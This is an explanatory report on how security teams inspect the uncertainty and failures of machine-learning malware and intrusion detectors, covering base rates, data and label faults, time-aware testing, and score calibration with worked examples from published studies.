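# Inspecting the Uncertainty and Failures of Machine-Learning Detectors in Security Operations

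## What a detector outputs and what there is to inspect

A machine-learning detector is a program that has learned from past examples to tell malicious computer activity from harmless activity. Its input may be a file, an internet domain, a network connection or a record of a user's actions, and its output is a score. An organisation's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks, uses such detectors. Detectors miss attacks and raise false alarms, and some of their scores rest on very little evidence. Inspecting a detector means finding out when its output is uncertain, where it goes wrong and why. The tools for this are plots, interactive displays and explanations of individual predictions.

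### From event to alert to triage

An event is one recorded action, such as a login, a file download or a connection between two machines. Firewalls, servers and monitoring software on laptops record events all day. The detector gives each event a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold chosen by the SOC or the vendor. An analyst then performs alert triage, the first decision on whether to close the alert, investigate it or escalate it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats. The team is often small. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical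 staff at two to ten people.

Many alerts come from hand-written rules ("alert on fifty failed logins in a minute") and involve no machine learning. Some of the best field data on alerts are about these rules. Analysts face much the same problem with both kinds of alert, but figures for rule-based alerts do not measure learned detectors.

The meaning of a score differs from tool to tool. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two tools during simulated attacks. A commercial malware detector scored files from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious) and displayed a confidence level beside the score. The confidence level was always 100%, which led one analyst to distrust the score. The other tool, Situ, gave network traffic an anomaly score, which rose as the traffic became more unusual. A new backup job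 can raise this score without being malicious, and a patient attacker with a stolen password may not raise it much. Some of the analysts confused unusual traffic with malicious traffic, even after someone had explained the score to them. When the analysts concluded that they had found malicious activity, they were wrong 57% of the time on average with Situ and 28% with the malware detector. With six analysts and 75 minutes per tool, the study cannot settle which tool is better, and it did not try to.

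### The base rate and its consequences

Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 events, of which 1,000 are malicious. The base rate, the share of events that are malicious, is 0.1%. The detector flags 900 of the malicious events, so its detection rate, the share of malicious events it flags, is 90%. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign events, so its false-positive rate, the share of benign events it flags, is 1%.

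| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious: 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. An analyst who opens an alert finds something malicious about one time in twelve. The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

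With a base rate this low, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% lifts precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate lifts it to 15.3%, and cutting that rate to 0.01% lifts it to 90%. The SOC can't get both improvements by moving the threshold, because a higher threshold reduces false alerts but also lets more attacks through.

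Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the arithmetic for a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that people stop trusting an alarm well before its alerts become that unreliable, but he based this on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships because he had no security experiments to support it.

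Later field data support this general picture. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million rule-based network alerts from four years at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to true attacks, meaning successful compromises. The data come from a single research network that was unusually open to outside connections, so the exact percentage will not apply to a bank or a ministry.

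A detection rate is also hard to interpret unless one knows whether it counts events or attacks. Those four years included eleven true attacks, yet 0.01% of 115 million is more than 11,000 alerts. Because one attack can set off hundreds of alerts, a detector may catch every attack while flagging only a tenth of an attacker's events, or miss one quiet attack completely while flagging 90% of malicious events.

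### Three sources of uncertainty

A score near the threshold can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty remains because malicious and benign inputs can look alike. One of the alerts that Moosmann and colleagues took from a working SOC came from a scheduled vulnerability scan, in which a company's own server probes its other machines for weaknesses. An intruder mapping the network can produce very similar traffic, so more examples of scans would not help a detector that works from the traffic alone. Adding the company's asset database as an input would help. It listed the server as a scanner, and all twelve analysts in the study judged the alert correctly. The amount of data uncertainty therefore depends on which features the detector receives.

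Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from having too few similar examples in the training data. For example, a file detector trained almost entirely on Windows programs may receive its first macOS programs. Malicious and benign macOS programs may be easy to tell apart, but the detector hasn't been trained to do so. Adding macOS examples to the training data would fix this. The detector's score may not reveal the problem, because a model can produce an extreme score for an input unlike anything in its training data.

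Label uncertainty is uncertainty about the correct answers used to judge a detector. Of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied, at least 27% recorded attack attempts that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning alerts that fired correctly on activity with a legitimate business reason. Whether a failed attempt counts as malicious is a matter of definition. With the same detection rules, 0.01% of the alerts count as malicious if only successful compromises are included, and at least 27% do if failed attempts are included too. A model trained on such labels learns whichever definition the labellers used, and may learn a mixture if they were inconsistent.

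Even a careful study can leave a label in doubt. Another case that Moosmann and colleagues used involved a routine Windows check for an internet connection. Their table of cases lists the alert as a trivial false positive, but a footnote in the same paper calls it a true alarm because the machine should never have generated that traffic.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The detector in the worked example has an accuracy of 98.99%, which is lower than the 99.9% a detector would score if it never raised an alert.

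Missed attacks barely affect such a figure because the 100 missed events are only one ten-thousandth of the total, yet any of them could be the start of a serious breach. Misses are also the hardest failures to count in practice, since there is no alert to review. Yang and colleagues could count them only because the SOC had written forensic reports on attacks it had discovered by any means. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks in the period. That total excludes attacks nobody discovered, so the true share may be higher.

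False alerts are also easy to overlook, because benign events outnumber them a hundred to one, but they affect how analysts work. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts under a constant stream of poor alerts switch off whole categories or skim by severity label, which leaves blind spots where attackers can go unnoticed.

Counting right and wrong verdicts on files similar to the training data does not reveal whether a detector is right for the wrong reason. For example, if most of the malicious files in a training set had passed through the same compression tool, a detector could learn to flag the tool. It could then score very well on similar files until a legitimate software company adopted the tool or attackers stopped using it.

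Moosmann and colleagues measured the same gap in people. Twelve analysts from one SOC judged six real cases in half an hour and wrote down their reasons. Of their 72 decisions, 60 (83%) were right, but only 22 of those 60 came with a correct explanation; 35 came with a wrong or vague one and three with none. Eleven of the twelve analysts correctly called traffic from the company's own developers a false alarm, but only one could explain why it was false. Time pressure probably accounts for part of this, and some analysts may have known more than they wrote. The study did not measure how often detectors are right by accident. It does suggest that a SOC cannot count on its analysts' verdicts to expose a detector's bad reasons, because the analysts may also have bad reasons for agreeing with the detector.

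### Who inspects, and what they need

*A visual analytics loop for supporting model development* (Chen, Walton and Maguire, 2015) starts from the premise that every model is sensitive to departures from the setting in which it was developed, so development has to continue after deployment. The loop, which was developed at Oxford, uses visual analytics, the combination of automatic analysis with interactive plots, and assigns the work to monitors, analysts and modelers. The prototype dealt with insider threats, in which employees misuse access that their company granted them. These threats are hard for any fixed model to detect because a malicious insider logs in with a valid password and normal behaviour changes whenever someone changes jobs.

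In a SOC, the monitor is the person watching alerts arrive. Monitors need to quickly see a score with a plain meaning and a few facts about the machine or user involved. Where those facts appear on the screen matters a lot. The analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and they hadn't found it in time.

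To investigate, the analyst needs to know which properties of the file or connection raised the score and what earlier cases looked like. One Navy analyst told Oesch and colleagues that the malware score seemed accurate but that the tool should explain its reasons better. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) also call for alarms that analysts can interpret and act on promptly.

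The modeler, who builds and repairs the detector, can rarely work from a single alert. Modelers need many errors, along with the training data and labels, and a way to act on what they find. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a survey covering machine learning in general, reports what people changed after inspecting a model visually. They adjusted the model's settings in 39 workflows, its features in 28, the selection of samples in 25 and the data itself in 20. Another 28 workflows let people evaluate a model but not change it. Findings from those tools can still influence later development, but somebody has to transfer them by hand. This is harder when a SOC buys its detector from a vendor, because the modeler works for another company.

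### What a plot adds to a metric

Plots can reveal patterns in a detector's errors that nobody has thought to measure. In the worked example, the 1% false-positive rate could come from 9,990 unrelated mistakes, or one misconfigured printer could be triggering most of them. A simple chart of alerts per machine would show which. The 2014 workshop paper *Visualizing Accuracy to Improve Predictive Model Performance* explored using interactive plots in this way, to find the features that accompany wrong predictions and the subgroups that a model predicts badly.

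Yang and colleagues' timeline of a real break-in shows a failure that a count of alerts would hide. In November 2021 an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The incident produced about 1,100 alerts, so a count would record it as detected. The timeline shows that the rules missed the break-in itself, and that nearly all the alerts came afterward, when the compromised server was scanning other machines and guessing passwords.

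Practitioners seem to agree that a single performance metric is not enough to judge a model. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 27 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom clearly disagreed that one well-designed metric would suffice. The sample is small, and people who answer a questionnaire about visualisation are probably already in favour of it. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2025) covers 542 visualisation techniques collected by autumn 2023, but the number of techniques is not evidence that they work in a SOC.

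Another concern from the questionnaire was that people who steer a model by looking at plots may fish for the result they want, which undermines any later claim of statistical significance. A pattern found in a plot is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on data that was not used to find it.

### The order of the work

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues divide trust in a model into five levels: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the finished model and its evaluation. They separate these levels because weaknesses accumulate from one stage to the next, which is a good reason to begin an inspection with the data, the labels and the design of the test. If copies of the test files are also in the training set, the measured detection rate is unreliable, and so is every plot based on it.

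The modeler next checks the scores, mainly for calibration, or whether nine in ten events scored 0.9 are malicious. This check covers only inputs like those in the test, so the modeler also has to look for unfamiliar ones. These become more common with concept drift, the change over time in what malicious and benign activity look like. The remaining errors are easier to understand in groups than one at a time. Once a group shows a recognisable pattern, the modeler can try to explain it, often with an attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. A plausible explanation can still misdescribe what the model computed, so it needs testing before analysts see it beside the detector's confidence. Some SOCs now also use language models to summarise or judge alerts, and all of these checks are harder to carry out on their prose output.

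## Ruling out faults in the data, the labels and the test

A detector's measured detection rate depends on more than the detector itself. Files have to reach it, a parser has to turn each file into features, and someone has to supply correct labels to check its verdicts against. A fault in any of these steps can make a sound detector look broken. A badly designed test can also make a weak detector look excellent, which is harder to notice because few people investigate a good result.

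It makes sense to run the checks in roughly the order in which the data travel, since an early fault spoils all the later figures:

1. Did the usual volume of data arrive from each source?
2. Did the detector return a score for nearly all of it?
3. Did the parser treat each file as the type it really is?
4. How many inputs have labels, where did the labels come from, and how old are they?
5. If the figures compare two detectors, did both score the same inputs?
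6. Does the test resemble deployment in its dates, its sources and its share of malicious inputs?

If a fall in performance survives all of these, the modeler can start to suspect the model.

### The views of a monitoring dashboard

*AI Total* (Sopan and Berlin, 2021) describes a web dashboard that the security company Sophos uses to monitor its models on live data. The models classify files, web addresses and emails. The dashboard plots their results alongside those of outside vendors' products, and the paper calls both the models and the products "engines".

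The opening tab, Model Metrics, shows each engine's detection rate and false-positive rate as bars, by default for the last two weeks. It also shows both rates over time, the share of incoming files that each engine scanned, and an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Sopan and Berlin read a gradual decline as a sign of concept drift and a sudden drop as a sign that the incoming data changed. These are rules of thumb, since a new attack campaign can also cause a sudden drop, and then the model really is missing attacks.

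Coverage is the share of inputs that an engine scored. If it falls below a set level, a red border appears around the engine's bars to show that the rates were calculated from only part of the data. Low coverage for one engine suggests a fault in its scoring. If coverage is low for every engine, the labels may also be unreliable, because Sophos labels files partly by a weighted vote of the outside vendors.

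Moving a slider changes the model's threshold and redraws the rates and the curve, which helps distinguish a badly placed threshold from a bad model. If a small move restores the detection rate with only a few extra false alarms, the scores still rank most malicious files above benign ones and only the threshold needs changing. Like any pattern found in a plot, the new threshold then needs testing on fresh data, because a threshold that looked best on the last two weeks will probably do worse on the next two.

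The Data Quality tab covers the pipeline. One chart tracks the percentages of files that are missing from a source, lack a label or lack a file type. Others show how many malicious, benign and unlabelled files the engines scanned each day. If the malicious and benign volumes collapse on the same day, a feed has probably gone down, since attackers and software companies are unlikely to have stopped producing files at the same time.

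The Prediction Breakdown tab divides the results into slices, which are subsets of inputs that share a property. One table groups files by malware family and another by file type. Each row shows how many files the model detected and missed, with the detection rate coloured from blue (high) to orange (low). In one screenshot, the model catches only 13% of the files in one Trojan family, a weakness that an overall rate could easily hide. Clicking on a row shows details of its files. Sophos's threat researchers asked for this feature, and Sopan and Berlin report that people rarely use it but find it very useful when they do.

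Detection rates broken down by malware family depend on how antivirus vendors name the families, which varies widely. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) used 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through dozens of antivirus products. Symantec's names divided the malware into 3,135 families and McAfee's into 408,646, so many of McAfee's families had too few files for a detection rate to mean much.

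### Comparing detectors that scored different files

Detectors often fail to score some files, and the failures may not be random. Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive, 600 from familiar families and 400 from new ones. Detector A scans all of them, but Detector B fails to open half, including most of the new ones.

| | Familiar files caught | New files caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on all 1,000 files | 570 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 77% |
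| B, on the 500 files it scanned | 360 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 80% |
| A, on the same 500 files | 380 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 86% |

Detector A is better on both kinds of file, but B scores higher overall, 80% to 77%, because it skipped most of the difficult files. On the 500 files that both detectors scanned, A scores 86% and B scores 80%.

AI Total has two controls for this problem. A checkbox keeps only the files that Sophos's own model scored. A slider, the "data coverage equalizer", keeps only the files that at least a chosen percentage of the engines scored. At 0% it keeps every file, and at 100% all the engines are compared on the same files, as A and B are in the last two rows of the table.

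A fair comparison leaves out files that some engines didn't scan, so it has less data. If a third engine had scanned only 40 of the files, the 100% setting would leave at most 40, and a single file would move the detection rate by 2.5 percentage points or more. The remaining files may also be unrepresentative. In the example, new families make up 40% of the files that arrived but only 20% of the shared sample, so A's 86% overstates how well it does on the full stream. The paper's main screenshot shows the slider at 50%, which is a compromise. It helps to try several settings and, if the ranking changes, to find out why. Files that an engine couldn't open need a separate count, because an engine that returns no verdict on a file doesn't protect the customer from it.

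### Two faults that looked like model failures

Sophos's data scientists noticed that the performance of their model for Microsoft Office files had suddenly fallen. A red border indicated that the model had not scanned all of its data. On the Data Quality tab they found an unexpected spike in incoming files, and the table of file types showed that most of these were Excel documents, as were most of the malicious files that the model missed. When they filtered out the Excel files, performance recovered. They attributed the fall to a month-long surge of malformed Excel files that the model had failed to scan.

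This locates the fault but doesn't fully rule out a fault in the model. Sopan and Berlin also mention that the surge differed from the training data, and removing a slice of data on which a model does badly will raise its average whatever the cause. Sophos itself labeled some of those Excel files malicious, so for a customer they were still misses.

In the other case, a model for PDF files had a low detection rate on one malware family. A data scientist examined some of the sample files and found that they were Gzip archives with PDFs inside. The model had parsed each archive as if it were a PDF. The team fixed the parsing. Retraining would have been the wrong remedy because the model had never received the contents of the PDFs.

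Both cases were reported by the dashboard's builders, Sopan and Berlin, who did no controlled study and write that they hope to evaluate it in more depth later. They don't report how long the same diagnosis would have taken with ordinary database queries, or whether the dashboard ever misled anyone. The cases are good evidence that such faults happen in a working company, but much weaker evidence that this design is the best way to find them.

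### Training on the future

Ten-fold cross-validation is a standard way to test a classifier. The modeler splits the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The method works well if future inputs resemble past ones. Malware, however, comes in families of closely related variants, and a random split puts some variants of nearly every family into the training set. The detector then trains on files that did not yet exist when some of the test files appeared, which no deployed detector can do.

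Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They re-ran two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, and reported the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Design of the test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
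|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same dates, 90% malware in training and test | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The middle row is the realistic one, and Pendlebury and colleagues imposed three rules to get it. First, every training file must be older than every test file. Second, the malicious and benign files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by an Android function introduced after the malware was written. Third, the share of malware in the test must match the share in the wild.

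They also plotted performance month by month, which gives a time-decay curve. To compare curves they defined the area under time (AUT), where f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, as does a steady score of 0.7, so it helps to look at the curve as well as the number. A third detector, a neural network, had the highest AUT over the two years at 0.64, but Drebin beat it in the first few months. A team that retrains every quarter might therefore prefer Drebin. The curves all dip in the last three months, and Pendlebury and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of apps from that period, so the volume of data needs checking here too. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform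 consistently over time.

Results from a single split by date can still mislead. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets from the same years that both obeyed the three rules. Five detectors all scored higher on one dataset than on the other, partly because of what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. On the harder dataset, they trained each detector on one year, tested it on the next, and then moved the window along. Drebin's AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the year, and MalScan's ranged from 0.42 to 0.83. MalScan scored clearly below Drebin in the first three splits but above it in the last, so a test on the last split alone would have wrongly ranked MalScan as the better detector. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several splits.

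All of this depends on knowing when a file appeared. The build date inside an Android app is unreliable because attackers can change it and development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. Old malware also reappears years later. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app entered the store, but Windows programs have no central store to record such a date. A SOC that tests on its own traffic is better placed because its logs should record when each file arrived.

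### Unrealistic mixtures of files

In the 90% row of the table above, both detectors score close to perfect even though the dates are in the right order. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a similar mixture, with 86% malware. Training mostly on malware makes a detector more likely to flag apps, and false alarms barely lower the score when the test has few benign apps. A program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.95 on a test with 90% malware, about the same as both detectors, but only 0.18 on a test with 10% malware.

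Even 10% malware is a working assumption, since the estimates that Pendlebury and colleagues collected for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%. A SOC's event stream usually has a far lower base rate. The detector in the earlier worked example had a precision of 8.3%, but it would have a precision of 91% on a test with 10% malware.

Malicious and benign files may also come from different places. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. The detection rate of the Drebin detector fell from 96% to 85%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Drebin had partly learned where an app came from, since the address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted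 most towards a benign verdict. Later, Chow and colleagues took the two classes from different markets and got an F1 of 0.90 for Drebin. When they swapped the markets in the test set, so that malware came from the source that had supplied the benign apps, the F1 fell to 0.08.

Plotting the data and comparing a detector with a simple rule can show that a test is too easy. Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets in each ten-second interval of a network traffic recording in which the Mirai malware infects a set of household devices. The attack stood out, and all benign activity seemed to stop when it began. They then compared Kitsune, a neural-network detector, with a rule that flagged any interval whose packet count fell outside the normal range. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88% of the malicious packets and the rule detected 99.6%. They don't claim that the rule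 would catch Mirai in a real network, where an attack would be a tiny part of the traffic, but results on this recording can't justify Kitsune's extra complexity.

### Labels that come late or from a vote

Many malware labels come from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products. Researchers count a file as malicious if at least a chosen number of products flag it. Because the products often disagree, researchers have used various methods to combine their verdicts. *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) documents these methods in a survey of 115 papers that used VirusTotal.

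If a detector catches a new threat that the vendors have not yet detected, a vote of this kind labels the threat benign and the catch counts as a false alarm. Sophos has run into this problem, and its data scientists send suspicious clusters of false positives to the threat researchers for a second look. Miller and colleagues also point out that a vendor that wrongly flags a file makes a malicious label more likely, which hides the vendor's own mistake.

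The votes change over time as well. In Miller and colleagues' data, 29.6% of the programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. They therefore judged their detector by labels from rescans at least eight months after a file first appeared. They retrained the detector every week. When they used only the training labels that existed at the time, it caught 72% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. When they kept the same files in the same order but took the training labels from the later rescans, the measured detection rate rose to 91%. Switching to ordinary cross-validation added only one more percentage point.

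This seems to conflict with the Android results, where the order of the files made a very large difference. The results probably differ because a detector retrained every week only faces a week of new files, whereas Pendlebury and colleagues trained once and tested on the following two years. Late labels may well be the bigger problem for a detector that is updated often. Faster labels would solve only part of that problem. When Miller and colleagues simulated final labels arriving after four weeks, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 76% to 80%. With labels arriving after one week, it reached 84%, still below the 92% that the detector appeared to achieve when trained on labels that would not yet have been available.

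Real delays can be much longer. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that a label can take from ten days to more than two years to become fit to use. *ADAPT* (2025) gives one cause: sandboxes, the isolated machines in which analysts run suspicious files, can't keep up with daily submissions. VirusTotal also doesn't rescan its files automatically, and *Maat* (2020) reports that the accuracy of a fixed voting threshold fluctuated within four months. A dashboard of the last two weeks therefore shows provisional figures. The modeler can store the date of every label, train only on labels that existed at the time, and recalculate the results once the labels have settled.

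Dropping the files on which the vendors disagree tends to leave the easier ones. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps with one to three detections. Chow and colleagues calculate that a threshold of four excludes over 56% of the apps with any detections in AndroZoo, a large public collection. When Chow and colleagues lowered the threshold from 15 to 2 on one dataset, the best detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77, although changing the threshold on another dataset made no clear difference. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain files from a test set at all. This seems right for a SOC, which has to deal with those files anyway.

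### How common the faults are

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten such pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least in part, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these pitfalls. Of the 135 original authors contacted, 49 replied, and on average they agreed with 63% of the specific findings.

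*Beyond the TESSERACT* found a worse result, with 40 of 42 Android malware datasets breaking three or more of its recommendations. How serious this is depends on whether one accepts the recommendations, some of which are new and debatable, such as a fixed threshold of two detections. The two reviews share several authors with each other and with the original TESSERACT study, so they are not fully independent. Work on other systems has found similar problems, however. *EXE-Bench* (2026) reports that evaluations of Windows malware detectors still use datasets that cannot be compared and mostly ignore change over time. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research involving large language models, found at least one pitfall in every paper it covered, and the papers discussed fewer than one in six of these pitfalls.

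Applying the corrections together can greatly lower the scores. Chow and colleagues built a new dataset of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 by their own rules, with 10% malware. The best of the five detectors had an average AUT of 0.46.

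## Testing whether scores can be read as probabilities

After checking the data, the labels and the test, the modeler can check whether the scores can be read as probabilities. Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1 that can't safely be read this way, so a file that scores 0.9 may not have a 90% chance of being malicious. If the scores can be read as probabilities, a SOC can use them alone to estimate how many of tonight's alerts will be real.

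### Why 0.9 need not mean 90%

Some detectors output scores that are not probabilities. Drebin, for example, outputs a distance from the boundary between its two classes, and rescaling that distance to run from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. Neural networks output numbers meant as probabilities, but training pushes the scores of the training files towards 0 and 1, and the scores often come out too extreme.

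Whether a score can be read as a probability also depends on the mix of files in the training data. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files, and in a similarly balanced test, 90% of the files it scored 0.9 were malicious. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a file is malicious. In a SOC where 0.1% of files are malicious, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. If malicious and benign files otherwise look as they did in training, the odds after seeing the score are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

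Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, call a detector well calibrated if, for every score q, a share q of the inputs with that score is malicious. Calibration is different from accuracy. If one in 1,000 events in a SOC is malicious, a detector that gives every event a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find an attack.

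### Building a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares scores with outcomes. The modeler takes labelled events that played no part in training and sorts them into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, the modeler calculates the average score and the share of events that are malicious, then plots the share on the vertical axis and the average score on the horizontal. Points on the diagonal mean scores match frequencies. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low. A bar chart underneath showing the number of events per bin helps, because a point based on five events looks the same as one based on five million.

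Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of events in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share malicious in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of events in bin b and N is the total. Take 1,000 alerts that have only two different scores:

| Score | Alerts | Malicious | Share malicious | Gap | Weight × gap |
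|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, and both points lie below the diagonal. Anyone who treated the scores as probabilities would expect 780 malicious alerts, but there are only 620.

Some studies instead compare the detector's confidence in its verdicts with the share of those verdicts that are correct. A score of 0.05 then counts as a benign verdict with 95% confidence. The two versions can give different figures for the same detector, so it helps to check which one a paper or vendor uses.

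Label errors distort the reliability diagram. For instance, if antivirus tools are slow to flag malicious files, those files are counted as benign, which can push a point below the diagonal even when the detector's alerts were correct. Labels are also scarce for low-scoring events because analysts mostly investigate alerts. To fill this gap, someone has to label a random sample of events that raised no alert.

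### How rare attacks hide a bad fit

Suppose a detector scores a million events. Of these, 998,000 get low, well-calibrated scores. The other 2,000 are alerts scored 0.9, but only 30% of them are malicious. The gap between the score and the malicious fraction is 0.6 for the alerts, but they make up just 0.2% of the events, so the ECE is 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012. This looks excellent, yet a SOC that read the scores as probabilities would expect 1,800 malicious alerts and find 600.

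Li and colleagues found the same effect in real detectors. They trained four neural networks on the Drebin dataset of Android apps, about 12% of which are malware, and calculated both the ordinary ECE and an unweighted ECE in which every bin counts equally. A network called DeepDrebin had an ordinary ECE of 0.006 and an unweighted ECE of 0.104. The ranking of the networks also depended on the measure. DeepDrebin had the lowest ordinary ECE, while DeepDroid, which came third on that measure, had the lowest unweighted ECE at 0.059.

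The unweighted version also has a weakness, because a bin with a handful of apps counts as much as one with thousands. A better remedy is to draw a separate diagram for events above the alert threshold, where the SOC uses the scores.

Each slice also needs its own diagram, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If 160 of 200 alerts scored 0.8 are malicious, the point sits exactly on the diagonal. But if 95 of the 100 Windows programs in that group are malicious and 65 of the 100 Office documents are, the scores are too low for the programs and too high for the documents.

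Each split leaves fewer events per bin, so the points need intervals. With 420 malicious alerts out of 600, a 95% interval (by Wilson's formula) runs from 66% to 74%, so a score of 0.9 is clearly too high. With 7 out of 10, it runs from 40% to 89%. Even this interval is probably too narrow for security data, because the formula assumes independent events and alerts from the same attack are not independent. *Uncertainty visualization* (Hägele, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) also warns that even experts struggle to judge error bars correctly, so it may be safer to print the counts beside them.

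### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration adds a function that converts a detector's scores into better probabilities, without changing the detector itself. The modeler fits this function on labelled events that were used neither for training nor for the final test. There are three common methods. In the formulas, z is the network's raw output, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the function that converts it to a score.

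**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b:

p = σ(a × z + b)

The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. The shift can correct for a different base rate, as in the example where 0.9 became 0.9%.

**Temperature scaling** fits a single number T:

p = σ(z / T)

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, while 0.5 doesn't change. This moves extreme scores toward 0.5, but it can't correct for a change in the base rate.

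**Isotonic regression** fits a step function f that never decreases and that minimises Σ (y_i − f(x_i))², where x_i is the score of event i and y_i is 1 if the event is malicious and 0 otherwise. In the example with 1,000 alerts, it would map a score of 0.9 to 0.7 and a score of 0.6 to 0.5. It can fit any rising curve, but with few events it will also fit the noise.

Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, tested whether recalibration helps a system decide which of its verdicts to accept. They averaged the scores of a decision-tree model, recalibrated by isotonic regression, and a group of ten neural networks, recalibrated by temperature scaling. Recalibration reduced the number of wrong verdicts accepted from 147 to 96 on EMBER, a large collection of Windows programs, and from 209 to 88 on UCSB, a collection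 of mainly packed programs, whose contents are compressed or disguised. The number of correct verdicts accepted fell by less than 1% on each collection. Both tests used random splits, so they provide little evidence about performance on future malware.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibrating scores with an increasing function can't reorder the events. An attack that scored lower than a thousand harmless backups will still rank no higher than they do, so an analyst working down the list will reach it no sooner. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) makes the related point that a model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for identifying its own errors. For example, it could report its overall accuracy as its confidence in every verdict.

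Recalibration can change some rankings. Yumlembam and colleagues recalibrated two models separately before averaging their scores, which can change the order of the averages. Platt scaling can also move scores across 0.5, which can change which verdicts look least certain but not which events look most suspicious.

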